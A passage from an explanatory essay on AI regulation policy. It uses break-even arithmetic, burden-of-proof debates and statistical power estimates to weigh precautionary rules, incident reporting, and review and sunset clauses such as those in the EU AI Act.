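| Change to the example | Share of disasters the law must prevent |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The law costs $50 million a year | 5% |
| The law costs $1 billion a year | 100% |
| The yearly chance of a disaster is 0.5% | 40% |
| The yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% | The law cannot pay for itself |
| A disaster costs $10 billion | The law cannot pay for itself |
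| The law also prevents $100 million a year of smaller harms | 10% |

The yearly chance of a disaster is probably the hardest of these to estimate. Three years would pass without a disaster 97% of the time if the chance were 1% a year, and 99.7% of the time if it were 0.1%. Lawmakers who waited three years would therefore learn almost nothing about which chance is right, even though the law could easily be worth having at 1% and could never be worth having at 0.1%.

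Lawmakers don't need to be confident that the law works. If they think there is a 40% chance that it halves the risk and a 60% chance that it does nothing, the average reduction is 20%, which is enough to break even. But if they think the chance that it does nothing is only 40%, and there is a 20% chance that it raises the risk by half, the average reduction falls to 10%, and the law is no longer worth its cost.

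This calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to losing $1 billion for certain. Most people who buy insurance would pay more than $1 billion to avoid the risk of the larger loss. Critics of precautionary AI rules often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, but according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate its probability.

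The same arithmetic can justify almost any law if its supporters assume a large enough disaster. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the law in the example would need to prevent only one in 500. Supporters should publish their inputs and show which values would reverse the conclusion, and opponents should do the same for the costs they claim.

### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses. Altman and Bland write that it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is evidence that it works, but that a lack of evidence may not justify inaction on a public health hazard. Either argument can be applied to AI laws, because a critic can treat the law as the untested treatment and a supporter can treat AI as the possible hazard.

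Lawmakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so lawmakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, and those who wait may leave society exposed. The report found little evidence on how well current risk management works in practice, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. It recommends no particular policy, but warns that risks may not be low even when testers find none.

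The International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE, a research organisation that applies economics to legal questions, makes a serious case for waiting. In comments to the White House science office, it argues that regulation should correct demonstrated market failures, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. In effect, this gives regulators the burden of proof. ICLE names several costs of acting too soon:

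- Lawmakers lose the chance to write a more precise rule once they know more, which economists call option value.
- A rule written early may ban useful products and still miss the real harms.
- Legal review and paperwork cost small companies more in proportion to their size, which can keep new competitors out.
- Conflicting state laws multiply compliance costs. ICLE cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years.

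The last figure is for privacy laws, which cover far more companies than a law on frontier models. But lawmakers should count the benefits a law delays as a cost, along with its paperwork. The Cato Institute says regulation could slow life-saving inventions such as self-driving cars and healthcare tools. If the law in the example above delayed $800 million of such benefits a year, its total cost would rise to $1 billion, and it would have to prevent every disaster to break even.

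The option value of waiting justifies delay only if waiting produces information. It may do so for common harms such as scams. But for a disaster with a 1% yearly chance, lawmakers would usually get proof of the harm only after the disaster happened. ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 US law that postponed safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. That law required passengers to receive written warnings and give their consent, and regulators kept their power to protect the general public. An AI disaster, however, might harm many people who had never agreed to the risk.

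Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it, because companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. The paper also describes industries that used scientific uncertainty to delay rules. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". These examples show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not how often it is, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real.

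Casper and colleagues' example of the space shuttle *Challenger* is closer to the problem of small counts. The shuttle had nine successful launches before the 1986 launch that killed its crew, and they say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes in nine attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of failure as high as 28% on each launch.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that limited evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence and usually cost less. They respond to concerns about cost by noting that the largest developers have already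 promised to do much of what they propose. This reply is weaker for small companies, although a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 can exempt them from the most expensive duties.

They criticize, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt highly committal policies. But the two sides agree on a good deal. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, and for a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks policymakers to set up reporting systems that generate evidence. Even ICLE wants regulators to monitor how AI systems fail in practice. It differs mainly over whether new mandatory rules, especially at the state level, are a low-burden way to learn.

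Another option is to make developers prove that their systems are safe, on the grounds that they know more about them than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes several proposals of this kind, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets a regulator's standard. But a short record without disasters is too little evidence for a developer to prove that the yearly chance of one is below 0.1%, or for a regulator to prove that it is 1%. If the standard of proof is strict enough, whichever side has to meet it will fail, so by choosing that side lawmakers have in practice decided the question before seeing any evidence.

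### Reviews and expiry dates

Lawmakers who are unsure about a law can schedule a time to reconsider it. A review clause requires an official evaluation by a certain date, and a sunset clause makes the law expire on a certain date unless the legislature renews it. If the evaluation is inconclusive and the legislature does nothing, a law with only a review clause stays in force, while one with a sunset clause expires.

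The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires the European Commission to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The first report is therefore due three years after enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models begins. If the Commission needs six months to analyse the data and write the report, it will have two and a half years of incidents to analyse.

The table shows how common incidents would have to be for that to be enough. It assumes that each report takes six months to write, statistical power is 80%, exposure and reporting stay constant, and the record from before enforcement is as long as the record after it.

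| Time from enforcement to review | Usable record | Incidents a year without the law needed to detect a halving | Needed to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 98 | 710 |
| 3 years (first EU report) | 2.5 years | 20 | 142 |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 11 | 79 |
| 7 years (second EU report) | 6.5 years | 8 | 55 |

The first EU report could therefore show that a fairly common kind of incident had become half as frequent, if a comparable earlier record existed. A report at that point would be too early for the hypothetical country, where even if no incidents occurred, the result would take about two years and ten months to become statistically significant.

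A strict renewal rule would also end many good laws. Suppose a law halves incidents from 12 a year to 6, and the legislature will renew it after three years only if an evaluation finds a significant fall. With two and a half years of data from both before and after the law took effect, the evaluation has about a 59% chance of finding one, so about four in ten such laws would lapse. A legislature that repealed laws only after a significant rise in incidents would keep nearly every useless law.

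An early review can still change the decision, because costs are much easier to measure than prevented disasters. If the law in the invented example turned out to cost $600 million a year instead of $200 million, the break-even share would rise from 20% to 60%. Lawmakers could find this out within a year or two. They could also learn whether companies were complying and whether the definition of an incident covered the events that worried them. Lawmakers could write into the law which findings would lead to repeal, amendment or stricter duties. People who disagree about how likely those findings are may still agree on how to respond to them.

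ICLE recommends sunset clauses and periodic reviews for future AI rules. But frequent expiry dates may lead companies to put off investing in compliance if they expect a law to lapse. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) finds mixed evidence that regulation itself harms innovation, and more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially by smaller firms.

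Lawmakers could limit this problem by applying the sunset only to the most expensive duties. Incident reporting should probably not expire with them, because the record would then stop just when an evaluator could begin to compare incidents with and without the other duties.
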